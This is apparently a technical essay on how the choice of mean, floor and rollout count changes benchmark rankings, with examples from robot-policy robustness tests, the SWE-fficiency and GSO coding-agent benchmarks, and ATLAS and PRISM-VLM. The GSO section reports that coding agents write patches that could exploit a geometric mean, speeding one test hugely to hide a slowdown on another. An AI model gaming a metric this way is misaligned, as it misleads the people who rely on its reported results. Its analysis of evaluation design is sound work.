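The table lists the eight policies with no zero in any category, followed by MolmoAct2. The execution score and the average are published figures. The geometric and harmonic means are new calculations from the six published category scores, weighted equally.

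| Policy | Execution | Published average | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 86.7 | 68.7 | 71.4 | 66.1 |
| X-VLA | 71.7 | 61.2 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Cosmos Policy | 4.2 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 19.7 |
| π0.5 | 0.8 | 66.7 | 33.4 | 4.5 |
| Anchor-Align | 0.8 | 55.9 | 29.7 | 4.5 |
| FastWAM | 2.8 | 55.9 | 27.4 | 9.9 |
| π0 | 5.0 | 38.6 | 26.7 | 17.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 0.4 | 53.8 | 26.6 | 2.3 |
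| MolmoAct2 | 0.0 | 71.2 | 0 | 0 |

The other eight policies also have an execution score of zero, so they tie with MolmoAct2 under both new means.

The strangest result is that π0, an older relative of π0.5, ranks seventh of 17 by geometric mean and fourth by harmonic mean, although only OpenVLA has a lower published average. π0 ranks this high because it succeeds 5% of the time under the timing shift. In the categories other than execution, it scores 25.0, 53.8, 60.0, 19.2 and 46.3, while MolmoAct2 scores 63.8, 85.0, 65.1, 85.0 and 94.6. Even without shifts, π0 completes only 63.8% of its runs, compared with 97.2% for MolmoAct2.

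LingBot-VA's lead is easier to defend because it has the highest scores in the robot and language categories, in addition to leading every policy except X-VLA by at least 15 points under the timing shift. It is weakest in the observation category, where it scores 35.7 and MolmoAct2 scores 65.1.

For the 20 shifts that occur during a run, no policy has a category score of zero, and both means rank LingBot-VA first. It leads MolmoAct2 by 81.8 to 76.9 in the published average and by 82.5 to 80.1 in the geometric mean over categories.

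### Weighting and the choice of mean

The geometric mean in the table differs from the published average in its weights as well as in the kind of mean. It gives the timing shift a weight of one sixth instead of 4.6%, because that shift is the only one in its category. Calculating both means with both sets of weights would separate the two effects.

| Policy | Arithmetic, published weights | Arithmetic, equal categories | Geometric, published weights | Geometric, equal categories |
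|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 68.7 | 76.0 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| Cosmos Policy | 70.8 | 66.2 | 63.7 | 47.6 |
| X-VLA | 61.2 | 66.2 | 58.6 | 63.9 |
| π0.5 | 66.7 | 61.2 | 55.4 | 33.4 |
| π0 | 38.6 | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.7 |
| MolmoAct2 | 71.2 | 65.6 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary average with equal weights puts LingBot-VA more than ten points ahead of MolmoAct2, which drops from first to fourth. An evaluator who wants the timing shift to matter more can therefore get much of the geometric mean's effect by changing the weights in an ordinary average.

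π0 ranks above MolmoAct2 because of the type of mean, not the weights. With equal weights and an arithmetic mean, π0 is last of all 17 policies. It ranks higher only under the geometric and harmonic means, and does so with either set of weights.

The table also shows that giving a shift a small weight reduces the effect of a very low score on the geometric mean, but not the effect of a zero. Cosmos Policy scores 4.2% under the timing shift, and its geometric mean is 63.7 instead of 47.6 when that shift has a small weight. MolmoAct2's geometric mean remains zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

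Neither set of weights is neutral. In the published average, a category's weight depends on how many shifts the designers devised for it. The definition of S20 lists four interventions: a delay, a new control rate, a new replanning rate and a new action window. If the designers had counted these as four shifts, and each policy had kept its S20 score on all four, execution would have made up 16% of the average and LingBot-VA would have led MolmoAct2 by 70.9 to 62.6.

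Ma and colleagues describe a similar choice between averaging over tasks and averaging over individual attempts. The two averages are equal if every task has the same number of attempts. On *LIBERO-Plus*, where the number of test variants differs by category, they average over all variants, so larger categories get more weight.

### Replacing the zero with a floor

A floor brings MolmoAct2 back into the ranking, but its rank depends on the size of the floor. With a floor of 1%, its geometric mean over the six categories is 37.6, which puts it fourth, well ahead of π0. With a floor of 0.1%, the mean is 25.6, which puts it ninth, just behind π0. The two policies switch places at a floor of about 0.126%, a success rate of roughly one in 800.

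The weights determine how sensitive the comparison is to the floor. With the published weights and a floor of 0.1%, MolmoAct2 has a geometric mean of 54.5, compared with 33.7 for π0. π0 ranks higher only if the floor is below about three in 100 million. Under the equal-weight harmonic mean, MolmoAct2 ranks below π0 with any floor below 3.5%.

### Zeros inside the categories

MolmoAct2's zero appears in the six-category table because the timing shift is the only one in its category. When a shift shares a category with easier ones, a policy can fail completely under it without having a zero in the table.

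When the designers move or misalign the cameras, π0.5 succeeds in none of its runs in any of the four suites, while MolmoAct2 averages 16%. But the observation category also includes changes to the image itself, such as blur, and those raise π0.5's category score to 43.3. So each policy fails every time under one shift, but π0.5 has a geometric mean of 33.4 and MolmoAct2 has a geometric mean of zero. If the camera shift had its own category, both geometric means would be zero.

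The more finely the evaluator divides the results, the more policies have a zero.

| Scores averaged for each policy | Policies with at least one zero |
|---|---|
| 6 categories | 9 of 17 |
| 22 shifts, each averaged over the four suites | 13 of 17 |
| 87 separate scores | 17 of 17 |

The geometric mean over all 87 scores cannot rank the policies, but the number of zeros can. Ranking by zeros reverses the comparison between MolmoAct2 and π0 that started with the timing shift, since MolmoAct2 has seven zeros and π0 has 14. LingBot-VA, the leader by geometric mean over categories, has nine, and Cosmos Policy has four.

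Three of LingBot-VA's zeros come from one shift, which changes the shape of an object or container and the position from which the object has to enter the container. Under this shift, LingBot-VA succeeds 48.3% of the time in the first suite and never in the other three, where MolmoAct2 scores 100%, 100% and 41.7%. LingBot-VA still scores 52.2 in the condition category because the category contains seven other shifts.

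The leader can also change. Over the 22 shifts, Cosmos Policy has a geometric mean of 55.4 and LingBot-VA has 52.5, whereas LingBot-VA led by almost 24 points over six categories. X-VLA is third with 42.0. OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera is fourth with about 29, although it ranks 13th by published average. The other 13 policies each score zero on at least one shift.

The results are similar within a single suite. On LIBERO-Goal, where tasks include putting a bowl in a drawer, 16 of the 17 policies have at least one zero among their 22 scores. X-VLA has six, all in the condition and observation categories, so its good result under the timing shift no longer helps it. Cosmos Policy has none, and its geometric mean is 57.9, but it scores zero under the timing shift in each of the other three suites. On LIBERO-10, the suite of longer tasks, X-VLA is the only policy without a zero.

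Category averages can also hide a failure that most policies share. When the designers replace the target in the LIBERO-Object suite with a different object, 15 of the 17 policies never succeed. Cosmos Policy succeeds 20% of the time and LingBot-VA 75%, so the task is possible. MolmoAct2 scores zero on this shift but still averages 85.0 in the environment category, which includes it.

Each of the 87 scores combines two tasks, so a score can hide complete failure on one of them. The tables for shifts during a run probably contain an example. When an object blocks the place where the robot has to put its load, eight policies succeed exactly 50.0% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, the score a policy would get if it always succeeded on one task and always failed on the other.

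The same tables show that a high average for shifts during a run can hide a weakness that matters to a buyer who expects dropped objects. LingBot-VA leads that leaderboard, but it recovers only about 1% of the time when the simulator makes the arm drop an object and leaves the object within reach. MolmoAct2 recovers 67% of the time. LingBot-VA still scores 59.3 for the whole robot category because it copes well with the category's other two shifts.

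### What no successes in 240 attempts can show

A policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero in a test of 240. In a table, this sampling zero looks the same as a zero from a policy that can never succeed. Readers need to know the number of attempts, or rollouts, to judge how much evidence a zero provides.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not give the number of rollouts, but the scores suggest it. For most policies, including MolmoAct2 and π0, every score for one shift in one suite is a multiple of 1/60, such as 1.7% or 3.3%. This suggests 60 rollouts per suite, probably 30 for each task, and 240 over the four suites. If so, π0 succeeded 12 times in 240 under the timing shift, π0.5 twice, and OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera once. The scores of Cosmos Policy and FastWAM suggest different numbers of rollouts.

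Suppose a policy's true success rate is p. If rollouts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a long run of failures unlikely, so an evaluator can rule out any p for which the chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*REIN* (2026), a paper on training language models to recognise questions they cannot answer, derives this bound for a model whose sampled answers are all wrong. It notes that such a result does not mean the true success rate is zero.

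For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because 0.05^(1/n) equals e^(−2.996/n), which is close to 1 − 2.996/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this approximation, which they credited to Hanley, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients.

| Failures without a success | Upper bound on success rate | 3/n |
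|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% | 37.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 240 | 1.24% | 1.25% |
| 2,400 | 0.125% | 0.125% |

MolmoAct2's true success rate under the timing shift could therefore be anywhere from zero to 1.24%. A rate of 1.24% would raise the published arithmetic mean by less than 0.1 points. But the geometric mean over six categories could be anywhere from 0 to 39.0, treating the other five scores as exact.

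This uncertainty is large enough that the ranking of MolmoAct2 and π0 by geometric mean could be reversed. MolmoAct2 ranks higher if its true success rate under the timing shift is above 0.126%, and a policy with that rate would score zero in about 74% of tests with 240 rollouts. To rule out a rate above 0.126% at the same level of confidence, an evaluator would need almost 2,400 failures in a row. One success in 240 would have raised MolmoAct2's geometric mean from 0 to 32.5 and its published average by 0.02 points.

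Other parts of the ranking are more certain. Even 39.0 is below Cosmos Policy's 47.6, X-VLA's 63.9 and LingBot-VA's 71.4. Under the harmonic mean, MolmoAct2 could reach at most 6.9, well below π0's 17.2. So 240 rollouts are enough to settle the order of MolmoAct2 and π0 under the harmonic mean, whether or not that order is sensible, but not under the geometric mean.

A single success can also determine whether a policy's geometric mean is zero. OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera has a mean of 26.6, but it succeeded only once under the timing shift, and if that rollout had failed, the mean would be zero. A policy with a true success rate of one in 240 has a 37% chance of no success in 240 rollouts. Similarly, when the benchmark combines a moved camera with a dropped object, four of five policies score 0.0% and Cosmos Policy scores 0.4%, apparently one success. If an evaluator included that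 combination in a geometric mean, Cosmos Policy would rank first of the five whatever the other scores were.

Small tests make the problem much worse. Ma and colleagues ran one policy, LiLa-WAM, five times on each of 50 tasks, and the version they trained themselves succeeded in only one of the five runs on two tasks. A policy with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs in about a third of such tests. Ma and colleagues warn against reading the task scores as a precise ranking. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, describes one research team's stricter protocol, with 50 rollouts per task and condition on real robots and 200 in simulation. A zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to 5.8% on real robots or 1.5% in simulation.

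### Why the upper bound is a poor replacement score

Replacing the zero with the upper bound in the geometric mean can favor a policy with no successes over one with a few, even though the bound comes from the data and avoids an arbitrary floor. With 1.24% in place of its zero, MolmoAct2 has a geometric mean of 39.0 and ranks above π0.5, whose score of 0.8% comes from two successes. The policy with one success would keep its observed 0.4%, so under this rule a policy's score would fall when it went from no successes to one.

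*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the same objection to using the 3/n rule to compare medical treatments. The rule gives a pessimistic bound when there are no events, while an ordinary estimate is used when there are some, and mixing the two makes the comparison incoherent. For success rates the bound is optimistic, but mixing it with ordinary estimates causes the same problem.

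Bayesian estimation applies the same formula to every score. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on memory in robot policies, first assumes that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then updates that distribution with the results. After s successes in n rollouts, the mean of the updated distribution is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This estimate is never zero, even with no successes in 240 rollouts, where it is 0.41%, and it always rises with more successes.

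The result then depends on the starting assumption instead of the floor. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more initial weight to rates near 0 and 1 and estimates 0.21% for no successes in 240. MolmoAct2's geometric mean is 32.5 with the previous estimate of its timing score and 29.0 with this one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such supposedly neutral assumptions can conflict, and that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later calculations. They recommend using the information one has and keeping the whole distribution instead of a single number.

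### When 240 rollouts count as eight

The 1.24% bound depends on the rollouts being independent. Ma and colleagues list several ways pooled robot results can violate the usual assumptions, including differences between tasks and shared random seeds.

When a score is zero, the 1.24% bound still holds for the average success rate even if the eight tasks have different true rates. The chance that every rollout fails is the product of the separate chances of failure. Because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, that product is at most what it would be if every task had the average rate.

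If a policy starts each run of a task from nearly the same position and makes nearly the same movements, 30 failures may provide little more information than one. In the extreme case, the 240 rollouts are equivalent to eight independent ones, and the upper bound is 31.2%.

Eight is also the relevant sample size for a claim about other tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* argues that a claim that a robot can handle unseen objects should be judged by how many objects were tested, however often the robot tried each one. MolmoAct2's zero is likewise strong evidence about eight tasks at the chosen delays and command rates, but much weaker evidence about the other 32 LIBERO tasks. It does not show how the policy would handle a shorter delay.

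Faulty tests can also turn a zero into a small positive score. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) reports that five of its 200 simulated test scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. A spurious 2.5% under the timing shift would raise MolmoAct2's six-category geometric mean from 0 to 43.8.

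The researchers removed the five scenes for every policy and checked each remaining success on video. They report results out of 195 with a Wilson interval, a confidence interval that still works near zero. The simpler textbook interval has a width proportional to √(s(n − s)), so with no successes its width is zero, as if the success rate were known exactly. For 0 out of 240, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.6%. Its upper end is slightly higher than the 1.24% bound, mainly because the interval is two-sided.

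## Coding agents ranked by a harmonic mean with a floor

A few near-zero scores can decide a ranking even when there are many tests. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for coding agents, has 498 tasks, yet one of them carries a third of the weight in the leading agent's score. The benchmark measures how much faster an agent can make a program, so its scores are not robustness scores and can exceed one. But it combines them using a harmonic mean with a floor under the lowest scores, as an evaluator might easily do with a robustness table. The results for each task are public, so outside researchers could work out how much each task contributes to the ranking.

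### Scoring a patch against an expert's

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) collects code changes that programmers made to nine widely used Python libraries, including NumPy and pandas, and that made them faster. For each task, an agent gets the library as it was before the change and a slow program that uses it. The agent must edit the library so that the program runs faster and the library's existing tests still pass.

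A patch's speedup is the program's old running time divided by its new one. The agent's score on the task is the speedup ratio:

ratio = agent's speedup / expert's speedup.

If the expert made the program 5 times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the ratio is 0.24. A ratio of 1 means the agent matched the expert.

An empty patch, or one that breaks a test, counts as leaving the program's speed unchanged, so its ratio is one divided by the expert's speedup. The ratio is 0.5 if the expert doubled the program's speed, and 0.01 if the expert made it 100 times faster. The largest expert speedup in the benchmark is about 249,000, which would give a failed patch a ratio of 0.000004.

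The overall score is a harmonic mean in which 0.001 replaces any lower ratio:

score = 498 / (sum over tasks of 1/max(ratio, 0.001)).

Ma, Hashemi and colleagues consider the harmonic mean the most appropriate way to average speedup ratios. They added the floor so that near-zero ratios "do not dominate" the result.

### What one task can cost

Each task adds 1/ratio units to the denominator, and fewer units mean a higher score.

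| Agent's ratio | Units added | Compared with matching the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | saves 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | saves 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 0.5 | 2 | costs 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | costs 99 |
| 0.001 or less | 1,000 | costs 999 |

Beating the expert on a task saves less than one unit, however fast the agent's patch is. An agent with one task at the floor therefore cannot make up the loss, even if it beats the expert on all 497 others.

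If an agent matches the expert on 497 tasks and is at the floor on one, the denominator of its harmonic mean is 1,497 and its score is 0.333. An agent that achieves a third of the expert's speedup on every task would get the same score.

For each program, 1/ratio is the running time with the agent's patch divided by the running time with the expert's. If each program is run just enough times to take one second in total with the expert's patch, the whole set takes 498 seconds with the experts' patches. The same runs with the agent's patches take a number of seconds equal to the denominator, if no ratio is below the floor.

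### Ten tasks with most of the weight

In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited eight submissions to the leaderboard, using public results up to the end of April 2026. Each submission used a different language model with the same harness, OpenHands. For every submission, they calculated each task's score weight, which is its share of the denominator.

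| Tasks with the lowest ratios | Combined score weight, across the eight submissions |
|---|---|
| Worst one | 6.3–33.6% |
| Worst five | 31.4–73.1% |
| Worst ten | 58.5–82.8% |

So 2% of the tasks carried more than half of the weight in every submission.

The 33.6% comes from a task on which Claude Opus 4.5, the leader, had a ratio of 0.00134. That task accounts for 746 of the denominator's total of about 2,213. If the model had matched the expert on this one task, its score would have been 0.339 instead of 0.225. It beat the expert on 212 other tasks, but even if all those programs had finished instantly, its score would have been at most 0.249.

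A low weight for the worst task can be a bad sign. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranks last of the eight, has a denominator of about 15,900. One task at the floor would make up 6.3% of that, and five would make up 31.4%. These match the lowest figures in the first two rows of the table, so those figures probably belong to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its worst task has little weight because several others are equally bad.

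An agent can also get a near-zero ratio without slowing the program down. If the expert made the program 746 times faster and the agent changed nothing, the agent's ratio would be 0.00134. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues report that on only 1% of tasks did Claude Opus 4.5 pass the tests but slow the program down, while 9% of its patches failed the tests.

The penalty therefore depends heavily on how much the expert achieved. On one pandas task, the expert's patch made the program 20.5 times faster and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's made it 2.3 times faster, which adds about nine units. On another, the expert's speedup was only 1.38, so an agent that broke the library would add 1.38 units. Claude's correct patch on the first task thus added over six times as much as broken code would have added on the second.

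Most of these failures are avoidable. For each of the 411 tasks where the expert's speedup held up on four types of machine, Chen and colleagues picked the best patch from ten public submissions. The best patch achieved at least half of the expert's speedup on all but nine tasks, and at least a tenth on all but one. Dropping the tasks where one agent has a near-zero ratio would therefore often hide a real difference between agents.

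Luck could also affect the ranking, because each agent attempts each task only once. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues found that scores varied by less than 0.5% between repeated measurements, and concluded that differences in rank reflect real differences in capability. But they re-timed the same patches instead of asking the agents to write new ones. Claude Opus 4.5's score could have risen by half with a second attempt at its worst task.

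The paper's two sets of scores differ by much more than 0.5%. In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.041, GPT-5 mini 0.039 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.024. In the repeated measurements, they score about 0.008, 0.021 and 0.048 respectively, which reverses the order. Timing noise cannot explain these differences, which may come from new patches or a change in the scoring.

### Capping the penalty for one failure

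Chen and colleagues raised the floor from 0.001 to 0.5 to see how much it affects the ranking. With the higher floor, a task can add at most 2 to the sum of reciprocals, compared with 1 when the agent matches the expert. They chose 0.5 so that the most an agent can lose on one task is about the same as the most it can gain.

| Model | Official score | Score with floor of 0.5 | Change in rank | Median ratio | Tasks where it beat the expert |
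|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 0.904 | 1st to 3rd | 0.986 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 0.867 | 2nd to 5th | 0.950 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 0.952 | 3rd to 1st | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 0.944 | 4th to 2nd | 1.004 | 259 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 | 0.767 | 5th to 7th | 0.858 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 | 0.818 | 6th, unchanged | 0.919 | 185 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 0.888 | 7th to 4th | 0.993 | 235 |
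| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 0.613 | 8th, unchanged | 0.497 | 38 |

Six of the eight ranks changed, and 8 of the 28 possible pairs of submissions switched order.

GPT-5 fell three places and Gemini 3 Pro rose three. Gemini 3 Pro is slightly better on typical tasks. It has a higher median ratio, beat the expert on seven more tasks and failed the tests less often (14% of patches versus 18%). But GPT-5's official score is about 50% higher. Gemini 3 Pro's denominator is about 1,690 units larger, and two tasks at the floor would be enough to produce that difference.

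First place under the official rule is just as precarious. Claude Opus 4.6's denominator is 993 units larger than Claude Opus 4.5's, and dropping from a match to the floor on a single task adds 999 units to an agent's denominator.

With a floor of 0.5, an agent that submitted 498 empty patches would score at least 0.5. At least half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratios are below 0.5, and the floor treats them all as equal. Chen and colleagues use this floor only to test the ranking and do not recommend it.

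Intermediate floors would limit the effect of one failure and erase fewer differences. The next table shows how the floor affects the two invented agents that tie under the official rule.

| Floor | Matches the expert on 497 tasks, at the floor on one | Achieves a third of the expert's speedup on every task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.01 | 0.834 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.982 | 0.333 |
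| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.500 |

### Counting only expert-level patches

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a pass mark instead. An agent passes one of the benchmark's 102 optimisation tasks if its patch is correct and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. The score is the percentage of tasks passed. Each task is worth 0.98 percentage points, so no single failure can dominate the score, but a patch that achieves 94% of the expert's speedup gets the same credit as one that breaks the library.

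Within each task, GSO combines the speedups on several tests with a harmonic mean, which its designers chose to limit the effect of very high values. If a patch makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, the speedups are 1,000 and 0.1. Their geometric mean is 10, which hides the slowdown, while their harmonic mean is 0.2. Shetty and colleagues report that agents do write patches that could exploit the geometric mean this way. Because each task has a pass mark, a very low speedup can lower the overall score by at most one failed task.

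The eight audited submissions also appear on GSO's leaderboard, and the two benchmarks order 9 of the 28 pairs differently. GPT-5 is second on SWE-fficiency but seventh on GSO, where it passed only seven tasks. To test how much of the difference came from the scoring, Chen and colleagues applied each benchmark's scoring rule to the other's results. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The last row below is a new calculation from the published ranks.

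| Scoring of GSO | Scoring of SWE-fficiency | Rank correlation | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Harmonic, floor of 0.001 | 0.452 | 9 |
| Pass mark | Pass mark | 0.762 | 6 |
| Harmonic, floor of 0.001 | Harmonic, floor of 0.001 | 0.238 | 11 |
| Pass mark | Harmonic, floor of 0.5 | 0.905 | 3 |

Compared with using a different rule for each benchmark, using the pass mark for both made the rankings more similar, but using the harmonic mean for both made them less similar. This second result is probably because the harmonic ranking depends on a few very low ratios, and the two benchmarks contain different tasks. With the floor at 0.5, the harmonic mean agrees well with GSO's pass mark, so the disagreement seems to come mainly from the low floor rather than the harmonic mean itself.

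Eight submissions are too few for precise correlations. Leaving out just GPT-5 raises the correlation between the official rankings from 0.452 to 0.786. Agreement with GSO also doesn't prove that a ranking is right, because GSO doesn't account for how badly an agent fails.

### Is the penalty too harsh?

A severe slowdown hurts anyone who has to run the program, and many small gains should not hide it in an average. The arithmetic mean would be far too lenient here. The harmonic mean of the experts' speedups is 2.64, so if an agent submitted only empty patches, the ratio of its speedup to the expert's would have an arithmetic mean of 1/2.64, or about 0.38.

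Ma and Reddi (2026) argue against pass/fail scoring in *SWE-fficiency*, a blog post about the benchmark. If an expert makes a function 10 times faster and an agent makes it 1.1 times faster, they write, the agent has technically succeeded, but the difference matters to an engineer. This is a good argument against passing every patch that brings some improvement, but it does not apply to GSO, where that agent would fail.

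The benchmark paper adds that pass rates cluster near 0% for weak agents and near 100% for strong ones, whereas a ratio still rewards agents for surpassing the experts. In the audited results, agents beat the expert on 8% to 52% of tasks, so pass rates could still separate them. The harmonic mean also gives little reward for surpassing experts, as the limit of 0.249 for Claude Opus 4.5 shows.

The comparison with total running time is a stronger defence, but it depends on how often people run each program. The official score treats every program as if it took the same total time after the expert's patch. If that time is one second, a program the expert made 746 times faster counts as having taken 746 seconds before the patch, and one the expert made twice as fast counts as having taken two.

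An evaluator could instead assume that every program took one second before any patch, and divide the experts' total time by the agent's. If the agent left a program unchanged, its time would exceed the expert's by less than one second, however much the expert had sped the program up. If the agent made the program 100 times slower, the gap would still be about 99 seconds. This version would penalize slowdowns much more heavily than missed speedups, a distinction that the official score does not make.

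Chen and colleagues accept that a benchmark may reasonably punish severe slowdowns, but they object that the score alone doesn't show whether an agent is weak on most tasks or failed badly on a few. They consider a strong worst-case penalty appropriate for users who need to avoid disasters, while others may learn more from the median ratio or the number of tasks on which an agent matched the expert.

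As of 6 July 2026, the benchmark's designers had not replied on the audit's Hugging Face discussion page. The 2026 conference version of their paper keeps the floor at 0.001, which is too low to stop near-zero ratios from dominating the score.

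## Benchmarks where the choice of mean barely moved the ranking

A higher floor changed the rank of six of the eight coding agents, but rankings are often more stable than that. On three benchmarks from 2026, researchers replaced one kind of mean with another and got almost the same ranking, although one model moved about ten places. Their tables contain no zeros, and most models that do well on one part of a benchmark also do well on the others.

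### What a high rank correlation can hide

All three studies measure agreement between rankings as the audit of coding agents did, with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. Suppose two means each rank the same n models, with no ties. For each model, let d be the difference between its two ranks. Then

ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

For the eight coding agents, the squared differences between the ranks under the low and high floors add up to 34, which gives ρ = 0.60.

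The denominator in the formula for Spearman's ρ grows roughly as the cube of the number of models, so one model's change in rank barely lowers ρ when there are many models. If one model drops k places and the k models that pass it each rise by one, the squared rank differences add up to k² + k. Among 42 models, a drop of ten places gives a ρ of 0.991, and a drop from first to 27th gives 0.943.

A wide range of model quality also raises ρ, because most pairs of models are then far enough apart that every mean orders them correctly. But ρ doesn't show whether two similar models switch places, which is what a reader choosing between them needs to know.

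### Three stable rankings

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 language models on texts from 8,000 to one million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). It averages each model's scores over the text lengths and then over related tasks. This gives one score each for basic operations such as finding a passage, applications such as understanding code, and realistic questions about long documents. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three.

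*PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026) tested 42 small models that answer questions about images. It takes the harmonic mean of seven scores for abilities such as counting objects and following formatting instructions. One of the seven is close to a robustness score as defined here. It is the share of initially correct answers that the model keeps throughout as the tester asks it to reconsider, then expresses doubt, then suggests a specific wrong answer.

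*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) measures how much electricity 134 model configurations use per attempt on seven sets of tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the seven figures, and a lower mean is better.

| Benchmark | Rankings compared | ρ | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, up to 128,000 tokens | Harmonic and arithmetic | 0.995 | 3 places |
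| | Harmonic and geometric | 0.998 | 2 |
| | Harmonic and lowest score | 0.945 | 7 |
| ATLAS, up to one million tokens | Harmonic and arithmetic | 0.997 | 1 |
| | Harmonic and geometric | 0.999 | 1 |
| | Harmonic and lowest score | 0.988 | 2 |
| PRISM-VLM | Harmonic and arithmetic | 0.972 | 10 |
| | Harmonic and geometric | 0.992 | – |
| | Harmonic and lowest score | 0.946 | – |
| Energy | Geometric and sum | 0.985–0.995 | – |

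(A dash means that the paper gives no figure. Ranking by the sum is the same as ranking by the arithmetic mean.)

Huang and colleagues conclude that the type of mean matters little when comparing models, which is fair for their 26 models. At the shorter text lengths, the harmonic and arithmetic means rank only four of the 325 model pairs differently. Three of those pairs include Kimi-Linear, which is 24th by harmonic mean and 21st by arithmetic mean.

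All four disagreements are between models of similar quality. The same nine models fill ranks 18 to 26 under both means, and ρ is 0.90 for those nine alone, compared with 0.995 for the whole benchmark.

### Why the order held

When a model's scores are not too spread out, the harmonic mean is lower than the arithmetic mean by a predictable amount. Write each score as A + d, where A is the arithmetic mean. Then 1/(A + d) is approximately 1/A − d/A² + d²/A³. The d terms average to zero and the d² terms average to the variance V, so the average reciprocal is about 1/A + V/A³. Inverting it gives

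H ≈ A − V/A.

Two models can switch places only if this penalty, V/A, differs between them by more than the gap between their scores, which rarely happens in ATLAS. For texts up to 128,000 tokens, the recalculated harmonic mean is within about 1.5 points of the arithmetic mean for 25 of the 26 models. The exception is Kimi-Linear, whose category scores of 63.5, 47.8 and 29.4 put its harmonic mean 4.4 points below its arithmetic mean. The models in 17th and 18th place are more than ten points apart, and no model crosses that gap under any of the three means.

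The penalties are small because no category score is close to zero and models that score well in one category tend to score well in the others. The lowest of the 78 category scores is 29.4 out of 100. With texts up to one million tokens, the lowest is 9.9, for GLM-4.7 on applications. GLM-4.7 also has the lowest score for basic operations and one of the lowest for realistic questions, so it comes last under all three means.

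Averaging the ability scores first also kept low scores out of the harmonic mean. Huang and colleagues describe GLM-4.7's scores at the longest setting as near zero on almost every ability, with modest results on two. A harmonic mean taken over separate abilities would have been more sensitive to those scores.

Energy use is never zero, because every attempt uses some electricity, and it tends to rise across all the tasks at once. Letting a model reason at length before answering multiplied its energy use by about 3.7 on average. Configurations also differ widely, with some using up to 27 times as much energy as another that scored at least as well. The sum and the geometric mean therefore give similar rankings, even though a set of programming tasks typically makes up 25–29% of the sum and a set of simple instructions only 3–5%.

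In PRISM-VLM, five models score close to zero (below 0.1) on resisting pressure. This score is almost unrelated to the other six, with a correlation of at most 0.26 with each, while overall accuracy and the ability to answer several questions at once correlate at 0.95. The arithmetic-mean ranks below are recalculated from the published scores.

| Model | Resisting pressure | Mean of other six scores | Arithmetic rank | Harmonic rank |
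|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.078 | 0.633 | about 26 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.021 | 0.561 | 36 | 41 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.093 | 0.554 | 35 | 35 |
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 0.088 | 0.489 | 38 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.011 | 0.436 | 40 | 42 |

Gemma-3-4B has the lowest score in the benchmark but moves only two places when the mean changes, because it is already near the bottom. Claude Haiku 4.5 moves about ten places because its other scores are much better. A near-zero score therefore affects the ranking most when the model is otherwise good, which is also when a buyer would most want to know about it.

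The definition of failure can affect the ranking more than the choice of mean. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changes its answer before the tester suggests a wrong one. When Park and Kim counted only adopting the suggested answer as a failure, Haiku's score for resisting pressure rose from 0.078 to 0.776. The higher score is generous because it counts a model as successful even if it gave way earlier. Applying this definition to every model gives a ranking that correlates at 0.88 with the original, a bigger change than switching to the arithmetic mean produces.

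The choice of test data also affected the ATLAS ranking more than the choice of mean did. Changing the mean moved no model more than three places, but leaving out the retrieval tasks moved one model six places. Adding the longer texts changed the rank of 20 of the 26 models, and GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to eighth.

### Lowering one score towards zero

Five invented models show how quickly such agreement can disappear. Their scores under three conditions are:

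- P: 0.90, 0.85, 0.80
- Q: 0.80, 0.75, 0.70
- R: 0.70, 0.65, 0.60
- S: 0.60, 0.55, 0.50
- T: 0.50, 0.45, 0.40

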